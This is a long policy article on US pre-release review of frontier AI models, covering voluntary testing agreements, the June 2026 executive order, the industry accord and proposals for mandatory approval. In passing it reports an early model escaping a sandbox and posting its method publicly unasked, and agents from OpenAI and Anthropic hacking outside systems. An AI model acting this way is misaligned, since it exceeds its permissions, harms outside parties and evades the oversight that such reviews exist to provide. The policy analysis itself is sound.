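# Pre-release review of frontier AI models: voluntary windows, mandatory approval and the staged regimes proposed between them

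## What a pre-release review is and how voluntary testing began

A pre-release review is an outside examination of an AI model before the public can use it. It concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The examiner may be a government institute, a private auditor or an industry body, and it mostly runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. In the United States, the practice grew out of voluntary promises and agreements that companies made in 2023 and 2024. During 2026, AI companies, members of Congress and the White House proposed plans to make it regular, some of which would let a government agency block a release.

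### From training to public release

By the time the public gets a model, other people may have been using it for weeks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company announced in April of that year, gives an unusually detailed account of the stages. (A system card is the report a developer publishes on a new model's abilities and test results.)

A developer first pretrains a model on a very large body of data, then shapes it into an assistant in post-training. Anthropic saved snapshots along the way and also kept a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Testers need that version to find out the most a model can do, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. The slower tests, in which biology experts probed the model or participants worked on a task with its help, used an earlier snapshot because they took so long. Anthropic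 then compared automated scores to check that this snapshot was about as capable as the finished model. An early snapshot also gives outside examiners more time, but it isn't quite the model the public will get.

The next stage is internal deployment, when the developer's staff use the model. Anthropic was worried by early signs of Mythos Preview's strong ability, so it held a 24-hour alignment review before staff could use an early version widely. The review, which Anthropic had not held for any previous model, checked whether the model might do damage inside the company's systems. Staff had access from 24 February. Outside groups, including government bodies, tested the model for dangers such as cyberattack, weapons development and loss of control. Many trusted partners, which are selected organisations that get a model before the public does, had been using it for several weeks when Anthropic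 announced it on 7 April. Anthropic did not offer Mythos Preview to the public. In June it released a newer model in two configurations and described both in a joint system card. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 is for trusted partners and has the relevant safeguards lifted.

An examiner could review a model at any of these points, and the timing determines which dangers the review can catch. In one test of an early Mythos version already in internal use, a simulated user told the model to break out of a sealed computer environment and message the researcher in charge. The model did so, then posted details of its method, unasked, on several obscure but public websites. Anthropic wrote that it had not known how much risk such versions posed when it first used them internally. The one-day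 review before internal use missed this kind of danger, and a review timed to public release would have come too late.

The June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary review window of up to 30 days, which comes before trusted partners get access. The public may therefore wait longer than 30 days, as the lawyers Hayes, Jolson and colleagues point out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. Examining a model after release still has some use if the developer runs it on its own servers, because the developer can add safeguards or withdraw it. A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model, because anyone can download and keep its trained parameters.

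### Looking, advising, delaying and blocking

Proposals for "review" give the examiner very different powers. An examiner with the power to look can only access and test the model before release. One with the power to advise can also tell the developer what it found and recommend changes, which the developer is free to ignore.

The power to delay lets a reviewer hold back a release for a set time, perhaps so that testing can finish or so that software makers can repair flaws the model has found. The developer may then release the model, whatever the results. The power to block lets a reviewer hold back the model until it meets a condition, such as passing an evaluation, however long that takes. A law that grants the power to block is called a release gate. It is usually compared to the rule that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new medicine before a company can sell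 it.

If tests are inconclusive, the model is released when the examiner can only delay it, but not when the examiner can block it. Doubts about the quality of evaluations are therefore a much stronger objection to a release gate than to a review window, because a crude test does much less harm when the examiner cannot block release.

In practice, the power to review a model overlaps with the power to delay its release. A developer that agrees to a 30-day window delays its own release, though nobody could have forced it to. Hayes and colleagues note that the June order contains no penalty for opting out and no authority to delay or block a release. They also note that the federal government is a large customer for many of these systems, so its requests carry weight. By October, Conner was describing the administration's framework in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) as a "de facto" licensing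 system.

### The promises of 2023 and the first licensing proposals

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House published the eight commitments as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The most important one for pre-release review was red-teaming, which means finding a model's weaknesses by attacking it or trying to misuse it. The companies said their own staff and independent experts would red-team every major release within scope, covering biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, control of physical equipment, self-replication and social harms such as bias. They also promised to publish reports on their safety evaluations and to share information about dangerous capabilities with one another and with governments.

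The commitments gave no outside examiner a right to see a model. Each company designed its own testing and chose its own experts. The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful overall than the best then on the market, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a new model that only matched the best existing ones was not covered. An Associated Press report, published by Federal Times as *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden's AI safeguards* (2023), noted that the commitments left open who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. It quoted James Steyer, head of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, who said that many technology companies had a history of not keeping voluntary pledges.

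The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies meant them to last until regulation covered the same ground. Eight more companies joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

Researchers were already studying what binding obligations might look like. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argued that frontier models pose three special problems for regulators. Dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and go unnoticed. Developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in wide use. Capabilities also spread quickly, for instance through open release or theft, so safeguards on the original model stop mattering. The paper's 24 contributors came from universities, think tanks, a law firm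 and AI developers, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, though they did not necessarily agree with all of it.

Unexpected capabilities and rapid spread are both reasons to test a model before release, since harm may otherwise be the first sign of trouble and a recall may be impossible. Misuse is harder to review in advance, because a test may miss failures that appear only after many users have tried to break the safeguards. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted developers to repeat their risk assessments after release whenever significant new information about a model emerged.

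They proposed that the regime as a whole include safety standards, registration and reporting duties that would let regulators see what developers were doing, and a way to ensure compliance. They doubted that self-regulation would be enough. They suggested that government could give a supervisory authority the power to find and punish breaches, or could license the deployment of frontier models and potentially their development too. A deployment licence would let government block a release, but they had in mind a range of decisions, from unrestricted release, through release with safeguards, to no release.

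They offered licensing only as an option. They warned against both stifling innovation and moving too slowly, and conceded that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for use in law. As a starting point, they suggested looking at models trained with computing power above some very high threshold. The Associated Press reported an objection that was common in the same months: some experts and smaller competitors feared that such regulation would favour OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which could afford to comply.

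### The testing agreements of 2024 and 2026

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to the US AI Safety Institute, a government body within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024 the institute reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, announced in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each company would give this government body its major new models before and after release, which went well beyond the promises of 2023. The institute and the companies would also work together to study how to measure and reduce risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its counterpart, the UK AI Safety Institute.

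The memoranda let the American institute examine models and, with British help, advise the companies. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described them as not legally binding. The announcement did not set a minimum time for testing, require a company to act on a finding, or give the institute a say over the release date.

The agreements remained in place after the Biden administration ended. President Trump began his second term by repealing Biden's AI orders, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine recounts, and his administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI continued testing, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), and published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, although observers had expected it to turn from safety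 to speeding up AI. Chris Fall became director after his predecessor, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lost the job within four days.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having already renegotiated its older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 evaluations so far, some of them on leading unreleased models. Developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards, which matters for the same reason Anthropic kept a helpful-only version. Staff from across government could take part, and testing could happen in classified settings.

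The 2026 review was closer than the one described in the 2024 announcement, but its purpose was narrower. NIST now wrote of national security and international competition, rather than mainly of safety research. The examiner gained no new powers, and any change to a model that followed from a test would be what NIST called a "voluntary product improvement".

### Claude Mythos Preview

A month before those agreements, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another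 was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

Controlled tests gave similar results, with some limits. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then built a formal 250-trial test from those flaws and found that Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably, though the test left out some of the browser's normal defences. In outside testing, the model was the first to complete one private simulated network attack from start to finish, and it solved another that would take an expert more than ten hours, but the simulated networks had no active defenders. The model failed on a simulated industrial system and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

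The flaws in real software are the stronger evidence, because other people could check and repair them. Maintainers had patched the OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws before Anthropic described them. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

Anthropic responded by giving the model to defenders first. Eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi could think of only one earlier model that a developer had at first kept from the public entirely. That was OpenAI's GPT-2, and the worry about it had been far vaguer.

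No law or agency required any of this. Neither did Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, under which it had judged those risks to be low. A release rule based on that policy's thresholds would presumably have allowed the model's release. Anthropic restricted the model on its own judgement, and Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026) raised the resulting concern that other developers would soon have equally capable models and might be less cautious.

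Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, soon called leading financial executives to an urgent meeting about the model, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. On 4 May the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a government review process for new models. Officials had already told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about some of the plans, according to Bloomberg's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026).

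Mythos was probably not the only cause. The White House was also discussing a framework for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI that government bodies use, and *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said this work had begun before the model appeared.

For a few days the administration seemed ready to seek the power to block releases. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that future models with such risks should reach the public only after developers had proved them safe, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Within a week other officials had backed away from the comparison, as Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reported, and the order Trump signed on 2 June left review voluntary.

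## Voluntary review only: the June 2026 executive order and the White House framework

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, lets federal examiners see a powerful model early if its developer agrees, but gives them no say in whether it is released. Over the summer, officials turned the order into a working framework, which the White House showed to selected companies in August but did not publish. In September, six companies signed a separate accord on how they would regulate themselves.

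### The draft Trump did not sign

Trump had planned to sign an order on 21 May that reportedly had a review window of 14 to 90 days. The White House abruptly cancelled the ceremony after David Sacks, its former AI czar, reportedly warned the president that voluntary review could become mandatory. The order Trump signed twelve days later limits the window to a maximum of 30 days.

A 90-day review would have been hard to fit between releases. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and released Fable 5 about two months apart, and a developer working at that pace would always have had at least one model under full-length review. The signed order also has no minimum, so a developer could offer examiners a week and stay within its terms. If the draft's 14 days was a minimum, the signed order dropped it.

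The shorter window did little to address Sacks's objection, since voluntary 30-day reviews could become a requirement in practice as easily as 90-day ones. A separate clause about licensing is the part of the order that bears on his concern.

### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 of the White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out the rules on review. It gave three cabinet secretaries 60 days to set up the system: the Treasury secretary, the secretary of war (acting through the director of the National Security Agency, or NSA, which runs US signals intelligence) and the secretary of homeland security (acting through CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency). They had to consult the Commerce Department, which was to act through NIST, CAISI's parent body.

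Clause (a) required the officials to develop a classified process for measuring a model's advanced cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director designates these models after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and officials from the Department of War. The definition depends only on cyber ability, so it would exclude a model that was very good at helping someone design a pathogen but mediocre at hacking, although the companies' 2023 promises had covered biological weapons.

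The law firm Ropes & Gray said that because the tests are secret, developers may not know in advance whether a model crosses the threshold, and outsiders can't comment as they usually can when a federal agency sets a standard. The firm also thought that a foreign developer might get into trouble at home for giving its model to an American intelligence agency. Still, the case for secrecy is fairly good, because adversaries would learn from published tests which kinds of attack the NSA worries about, and a developer could train a model to score just under the threshold. The order does let officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

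Clause (b) required the same officials to design, together with developers, a voluntary framework under which a developer "would be able to" do three things. The first is to ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. Developers do not have to ask, so a model with the relevant capabilities could reach the public without anyone having designated it as covered.

The second is to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The access comes with protections for the developer, including confidentiality, cybersecurity, safeguards against insiders, and limits on what the government may do with the model or disclose about it. These protections matter because the model's trained parameters may be the developer's most valuable asset. The order left the details to negotiation, and Ropes & Gray advised developers to read the terms carefully before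 opting in.

Clause (b) does not specify what happens if the examiners find something alarming. There is no pass mark, no duty to fix a problem and no way for the government to extend the window. If the developer consents, the examiners can review the model and give advice.

The third is to choose trusted partners jointly with the government. In April, Anthropic had chosen the partners for Mythos Preview on its own. The order's stated purposes for early access are secure innovation and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure, and section 2 shows how officials expected this to work. It directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks, local utilities and others get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate the search for software flaws, verify those found and distribute patches.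 The plan resembles Project Glasswing with the government added. Examiners see the model first, defenders then use it to repair their systems, and the public gets it later. Ropes & Gray noted that partner status could be a commercial advantage, because partners would get the best models before their competitors.

Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a model. This writes into the order the "no FDA for AI" position that models should not need government approval before release.

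Clause (c) only stops agencies from reading a licensing power into section 3. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and section 5 preserves any authority agencies already have under other laws. Section 5 also rules out any right that a company could enforce in court, so a developer that felt pushed into a review could not sue under clause (c). The government did restrict particular models that summer.

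### What the 30 days come before

The order sets the window at up to 30 days before developers plan to release the models "to other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is one of the trusted partners and gets the model first. Clause (b) has no timetable for public release, but many news reports described the window as the 30 days before a public release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, for example, summarised the order as asking companies to share previews before models are "released to the public".

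Suppose a developer plans to give a model to its partners on 1 September. It could give the government access from 2 August. If the partners then spend five weeks finding and patching flaws, the public gets the model on 6 October, 65 days after the government first had access. A partner stage of that length is realistic, since many of Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the company announced it. But if the developer would have run a partner stage anyway, the review adds only the first 30 of those days.

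The early timing also makes the window a good time to measure what a model can do, but a poor time to check whether the released version can resist misuse. Partners may get a version without the safeguards meant for the public, as they did with Claude Mythos 5, and those safeguards may not be finished when the government examines the model. The order doesn't make clear when the 30 days should end for a developer with no partner stage.

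### The framework of August 2026

The order left most of the practical questions to the framework, which the White House negotiated with companies over the summer. At the start of July, the Financial Times reported that the talks covered benchmarks, timelines and who could access advanced models, according to The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026). An announcement seemed possible within a week, but officials took another month, finishing around the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

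On 4 August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies agreed to the arrangement and that the administration did not plan to publish it. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present for the discussion of the framework itself.

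Public information about the terms comes from unnamed people and press reports, so parts of it could be wrong. The framework reportedly covers models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk. Nolan's source said nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". It is also unclear how these criteria fit with the order, which uses a score on the NSA's benchmark to decide whether a model is covered. One possible reading is that the secret benchmark determines whether a model presents a national security risk, and the other two conditions further limit which models are covered.

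The most surprising condition is that a model be closed-source. In *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) cited three people familiar with the policy who said that open-weight models were exempt. Review before release is most valuable for these models because a developer can't recall them afterward. However, Dahlkamp and colleagues noted that open models did not yet match the top American ones, and a framework about the most dangerous capabilities could reasonably start with the models that have them. That argument weakens as the gap closes, and Nolan wrote that releases from the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI kept coming uncomfortably close to the American frontier. A voluntary American framework would probably have had little influence over those companies whatever it covered, so the exemption matters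 mainly for open-weight developers in the United States.

Exempt companies weren't sure whether to be pleased. They face fewer obstacles while they try to catch up with the leaders, but customers may come to prefer models that the government has reviewed. Even companies that work with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model for review if they wanted to.

According to Nolan, officials wanted nearly finished models for the review, not early snapshots, which leaves less time to act on the results. A mixed group of administration officials would run the review, with no single agency in charge.

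The reported security terms could matter most. During the window, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan took this to mean that the developer's own staff would have to stop using the model, or use it less, while the government examined it. If that is right, the framework covers internal deployment, which the order doesn't mention and which a review timed to release normally misses. OpenAI's agents had recently escaped from a test and hacked outside systems, and an unreleased model was partly responsible. But staff could use the model freely before the window opened, so a 30-day limit would cover only the end of the period of internal use.

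### The demand to publish it

Critics with different views of regulation objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything the Biden administration had done. Lori Trahan, a House Democrat who co-sponsored a bill to put oversight in civilian hands, argued that oversight belonged in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

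In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, sent a letter asking the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) relayed the coalition's argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers. Officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the preview, so they couldn't plan for rules that their largest competitors had already read. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

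The order offers little support for keeping the whole framework secret. It makes the benchmarking process classified, and there is a security reason for that. The voluntary framework is in a separate clause that does not use the word "classified". The White House could publish which kinds of model are in scope, what protections a developer gets and who conducts the review without revealing any test questions.

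### The accord of 29 September

By late September the administration was under new pressure because OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, in some cases during testing. A review aimed at public release offers limited protection against such break-ins. On 29 September Trump met the heads of the leading companies and published a one-page agreement as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "Super Intelligence" being his preferred term for AI. The document itself is titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

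Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump also signed. Amazon and Microsoft, which had both joined the 2023 promises, did not sign.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the accord's four "layers of controls and audits". Each company would monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team would check that these controls work, as would an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board would oversee the work and receive reports from the teams and auditors.

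The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates from the White House's statement, which names SpaceX where the September document named xAI.

| Layer of the accord | What the companies agreed in December | Date |
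| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire an auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

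The companies have to hire an auditor by the end of the year, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing any work. The board meeting is only something each company "will aim to" hold, according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The accord serves a different purpose from the June order. Its auditor judges whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so a company could receive a good report for controls that work as designed but are too weak. The accord also has no review window, and a company may release a model between audits. In other ways it goes further than the order, since it covers biological and chemical dangers, applies during training, and deals directly with models that hack outside systems on their own.

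Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but the White House announced no way of enforcing it, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump also said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety but named no members, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

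The signatories and their allies already disagreed about where the accord leads. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) noted that it refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Amodei stressed that the accord was only "a start", and Zuckerberg said much the same. But Sacks treated it as a finished achievement, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

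### The case for keeping review voluntary

In the opening section of the June order, the White House argues that the United States leads in AI partly "because we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It also treats capable models as a means of defence, and wants "the best and most secure technology" in use quickly against any threat. The defence argument is better than a general complaint about red tape. A bank can't use a model to find flaws in its software while the model is held for government review, and an attacker with a similar model will not wait for approval. Giving trusted partners access before the public reduces this problem, but only for the organisations on the list.

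Sacks objects to the queues that mandatory approval could create. He has warned of a "DMV for AI", referring to the Department of Motor Vehicles, the state office where Americans get their driving licences, which is known for long waits. Few people have both the skill to test a frontier model and the clearance to run classified tests, and several developers may finish models in the same month. If each model needs approval, the last in line waits for all the others, however safe it is. A voluntary window with a fixed end avoids this, because a developer can release its model on day 31 even if the examiners haven't tested it. But when the examiners are busiest, some models will get little scrutiny or none.

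Competition with China makes any delay look more harmful. Dahlkamp and colleagues describe the administration as trying to limit security risks without regulating so heavily that the United States loses the technology race to China. An American requirement would slow American companies, and a Chinese developer could use the time to catch up. How much this matters depends on how long the review is compared with the American lead. A month is a small part of a one-year lead but a large part of a three-month lead. The argument is therefore much stronger against an open-ended approval process than against a short binding window, and it gives little reason to prefer a voluntary 30-day review to a compulsory one of the same length.

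Flexibility is such a reason, because officials and companies can change a voluntary arrangement in weeks, whereas a law written around one generation of tests may be out of date before it takes effect. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said in September that technological advances had "rendered obsolete" the solutions in an earlier report by the House's AI task force. The administration also moved faster than Congress, which was still at an impasse almost four months after the order. But companies can't rely on a framework that officials can rewrite quickly and privately, which is roughly Thierer's complaint.

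The libertarian Cato Institute has supported the more open of the two arrangements. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the September accord as a path towards self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Trump gave a practical reason for relying on the companies: "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." Developers do know their own models best. They also have their own reasons to be careful, since "safety is how trust is earned", as Huang said at the White House, and customers won't stay with a developer they don't trust.

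On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Someone inside the company had seen the danger, so the problem was not a lack of expertise. The accord's auditors and board committees could help in such a case if they hear about the warnings and the company acts on their reports. Neither the accord nor the June order lets anyone outside the company force it to act.

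## Voluntary first, mandatory once the tests are proven: Hassabis's standards body

On 14 July 2026, six weeks after Trump signed the June order, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis asked the United States to set up a standards body for frontier AI in his essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. At first, developers would show the body their models voluntarily, much as under the order. Once the body's tests were proven, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market.

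A contributor to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, had already suggested in April that AI developers regulate themselves under federal supervision, as American stockbrokers do through the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Google adopted the same structure in a policy framework in June.

That month the government gave the companies a reason to want settled rules. An export-control order froze Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models overnight, and the company had no procedure to follow during the two and a half weeks it spent negotiating their release. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis called the crackdown on Anthropic "a bit of a wake-up call" in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

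### Which models would count

A model would be "Frontier-class" if it reached certain scores on a set of benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). The standards body would choose the benchmarks and scores and update them regularly. Any organisation with such a model would become a "Frontier Lab". The body would encourage these labs to publish technical details of their models, keep their own systems secure, vet key staff and fund enough safety research. Models below the thresholds, including most from startups and universities, would be exempt.

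In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with the computing power used in training, which a developer can estimate before training begins. A benchmark score is available only once there is a model to test, so a developer might learn quite late that it faces a review. But the score is closer to what regulators worry about, and it would catch a very capable model trained with little computing power. The June order also relies on a score, though that score is secret and measures only hacking ability.

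Hassabis wants the thresholds to keep pace with AI. If the body raises them as the best models improve, it will review only a small group of leading models, and its workload will stay manageable. But if the threshold rises from 60 points this year to 75 next year, a new open-weight model that scores 65 next year would escape review, although it could do much of what made this year's models worrying. That may be acceptable for hacking if defenders have fixed the relevant flaws by then. It is harder to accept for biological weapons, because human bodies can't be patched like software. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months open-source models could have today's hacking abilities and far graver biological and nuclear ones. Thresholds that only rise would fit badly with that forecast.

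Hassabis's rules could apply to open and closed models from any country. The framework that the White House finished in August reportedly exempts open-weight models, which cannot be recalled once released. Enforcing the rules on these models would be difficult, though. A government can stop the developer of a closed model from selling access in its market. But if a foreign developer published a model's parameters after failing the American test, the United States could do little about people who downloaded it, even if it stopped cloud companies from offering the model. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) also points out that a government that built a powerful model for its own military would have no reason to submit it, since it would not need American customers.

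### Thirty days and a changing set of tests

In the first stage, Frontier Labs would share models with the body "up to 30 days before release". As in the June order, this is a maximum with no minimum. Kahn summarizes it as "at least 30 days", which would be a much stricter rule. The order's 30 days come before trusted partners get the model, whereas Hassabis's come before "release", which he doesn't define. He also doesn't discuss models that a developer uses internally.

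The body would test for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk areas. Where national security was at stake, it would work with federal agencies and the US National Labs, the government's large research centres. Other tests would examine how models behave as agents, carrying out tasks on their own, and look for signs of deception or attempts to get round safety guardrails. The body would also check for good practice. Hassabis's examples are watermarks in AI-generated images and model reasoning written in words that examiners can read.

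It's unclear how the body would combine such different tests into a pass or fail. A developer either watermarks its images or doesn't, while signs of deception come in degrees. A high score on a hacking test can't be a failure in itself, since models go to the body because they are highly capable. Presumably a dangerous ability would count against a model only if its safeguards were too weak. The body would then have to test the safeguards too, on a version close to the one the public will get.

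The body would revise its tests, perhaps quarterly at first, and retire any that were outdated or saturated, meaning that the leading models all scored near the top. At first it would develop the tests in consultation with the Frontier Labs. Eventually it should be able to write its own held-out tests, whose questions developers never see. These guard against overfitting, where a model does well because its training prepared it for those particular questions. Outside auditors would help with assessments and new tests, and the labs would work with the body on critical vulnerabilities that emerged after release.

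Hassabis would also give the body the much larger power to coordinate a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if the situation became serious enough and this was "deemed necessary". He doesn't say who would decide this or on what evidence. The slowdown is the only coercive part of the plan that could affect models long before they are ready for release. Competitors who agree to hold back their products normally risk breaking antitrust law, so federal supervision might help even companies that already wanted to slow down.

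### "Effective and robust"

The essay describes the move from the voluntary stage to the mandatory one in a single sentence. Once the protocol "is shown to be effective and robust, formalisation could quickly follow", and frontier models would have to pass it before deployment in the United States. The word "could" means that even a successful protocol wouldn't automatically become binding.

Hassabis doesn't say who would declare the protocol proven. If the standards body judged its own tests, it would have an interest in finding that they worked, though its board members from industry might prefer to wait. A federal agency would be more independent, but it would need experts who could check the body's work. Congress could make the decision itself, which would give the result the most authority but probably take the longest.

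He doesn't offer a measure either. "Effective" presumably means that the tests catch dangerous models, and "robust" that the results hold when someone repeats a test or a developer tries to game it. Robustness is easier to check because examiners can rerun a test, whereas checking effectiveness requires dangerous models. If six developers each released a frontier model every two months, the body would conduct 36 reviews in its first year, and perhaps only a few would involve a serious danger. If a developer held back a model after a bad result, nobody would find out whether the result was right. Whether any existing test could meet a demanding standard of proof is a separate question.

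The quarterly updates complicate this further. If the tests are proven in June and the body replaces a third of them in September, the new set may or may not need fresh proof. If it does, the protocol may never stay proven for long. If it doesn't, the proof applies to the body's general way of working, and the mandatory stage depends more on trust in the institution than in any particular test. Not requiring fresh proof seems more practical, but a developer whose model had just failed a new test would surely object.

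Legal authority is a bigger gap. The president could create a voluntary body by executive order, or recognise one that companies had set up. A general ban on releasing models that have not passed its tests would almost certainly need an act of Congress, and the June order expressly disclaims any licensing power. So the tests could become mandatory "quickly" only if Congress had already passed a law providing for the second stage.

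Hassabis mentions no appeal for a model that fails and no procedure for fixing it and trying again. He also doesn't say what happens if the examiners don't finish within 30 days. In the voluntary stage, the developer can release the model anyway. Once approval is mandatory, lawmakers would have to decide whether the model can be released after 30 days or must wait for the examiners to finish, which could delay it indefinitely.

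Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and scientific director of the safety nonprofit LawZero, raised the problem of the missing trigger within days. Kahn reports that Bengio understood the pragmatic argument for starting with a voluntary system but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one. Bengio also called for independent audits of whether companies had met the standards.

### The case for starting voluntarily

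The first argument for a voluntary start is that people know little about how to test these models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, two of whose three writers are former AI officials at the NSA and NIST, sees "no settled science of frontier assessment". A law passed in 2026 that required models to pass would have to rely on untested pass marks. The government would block harmless models if the marks were too strict and approve dangerous ones if they were too lenient. These mistakes do much less harm in a voluntary stage, when examiners can compare their findings with how models behave after release, drop the tests that predicted nothing, and learn how long a proper examination takes.

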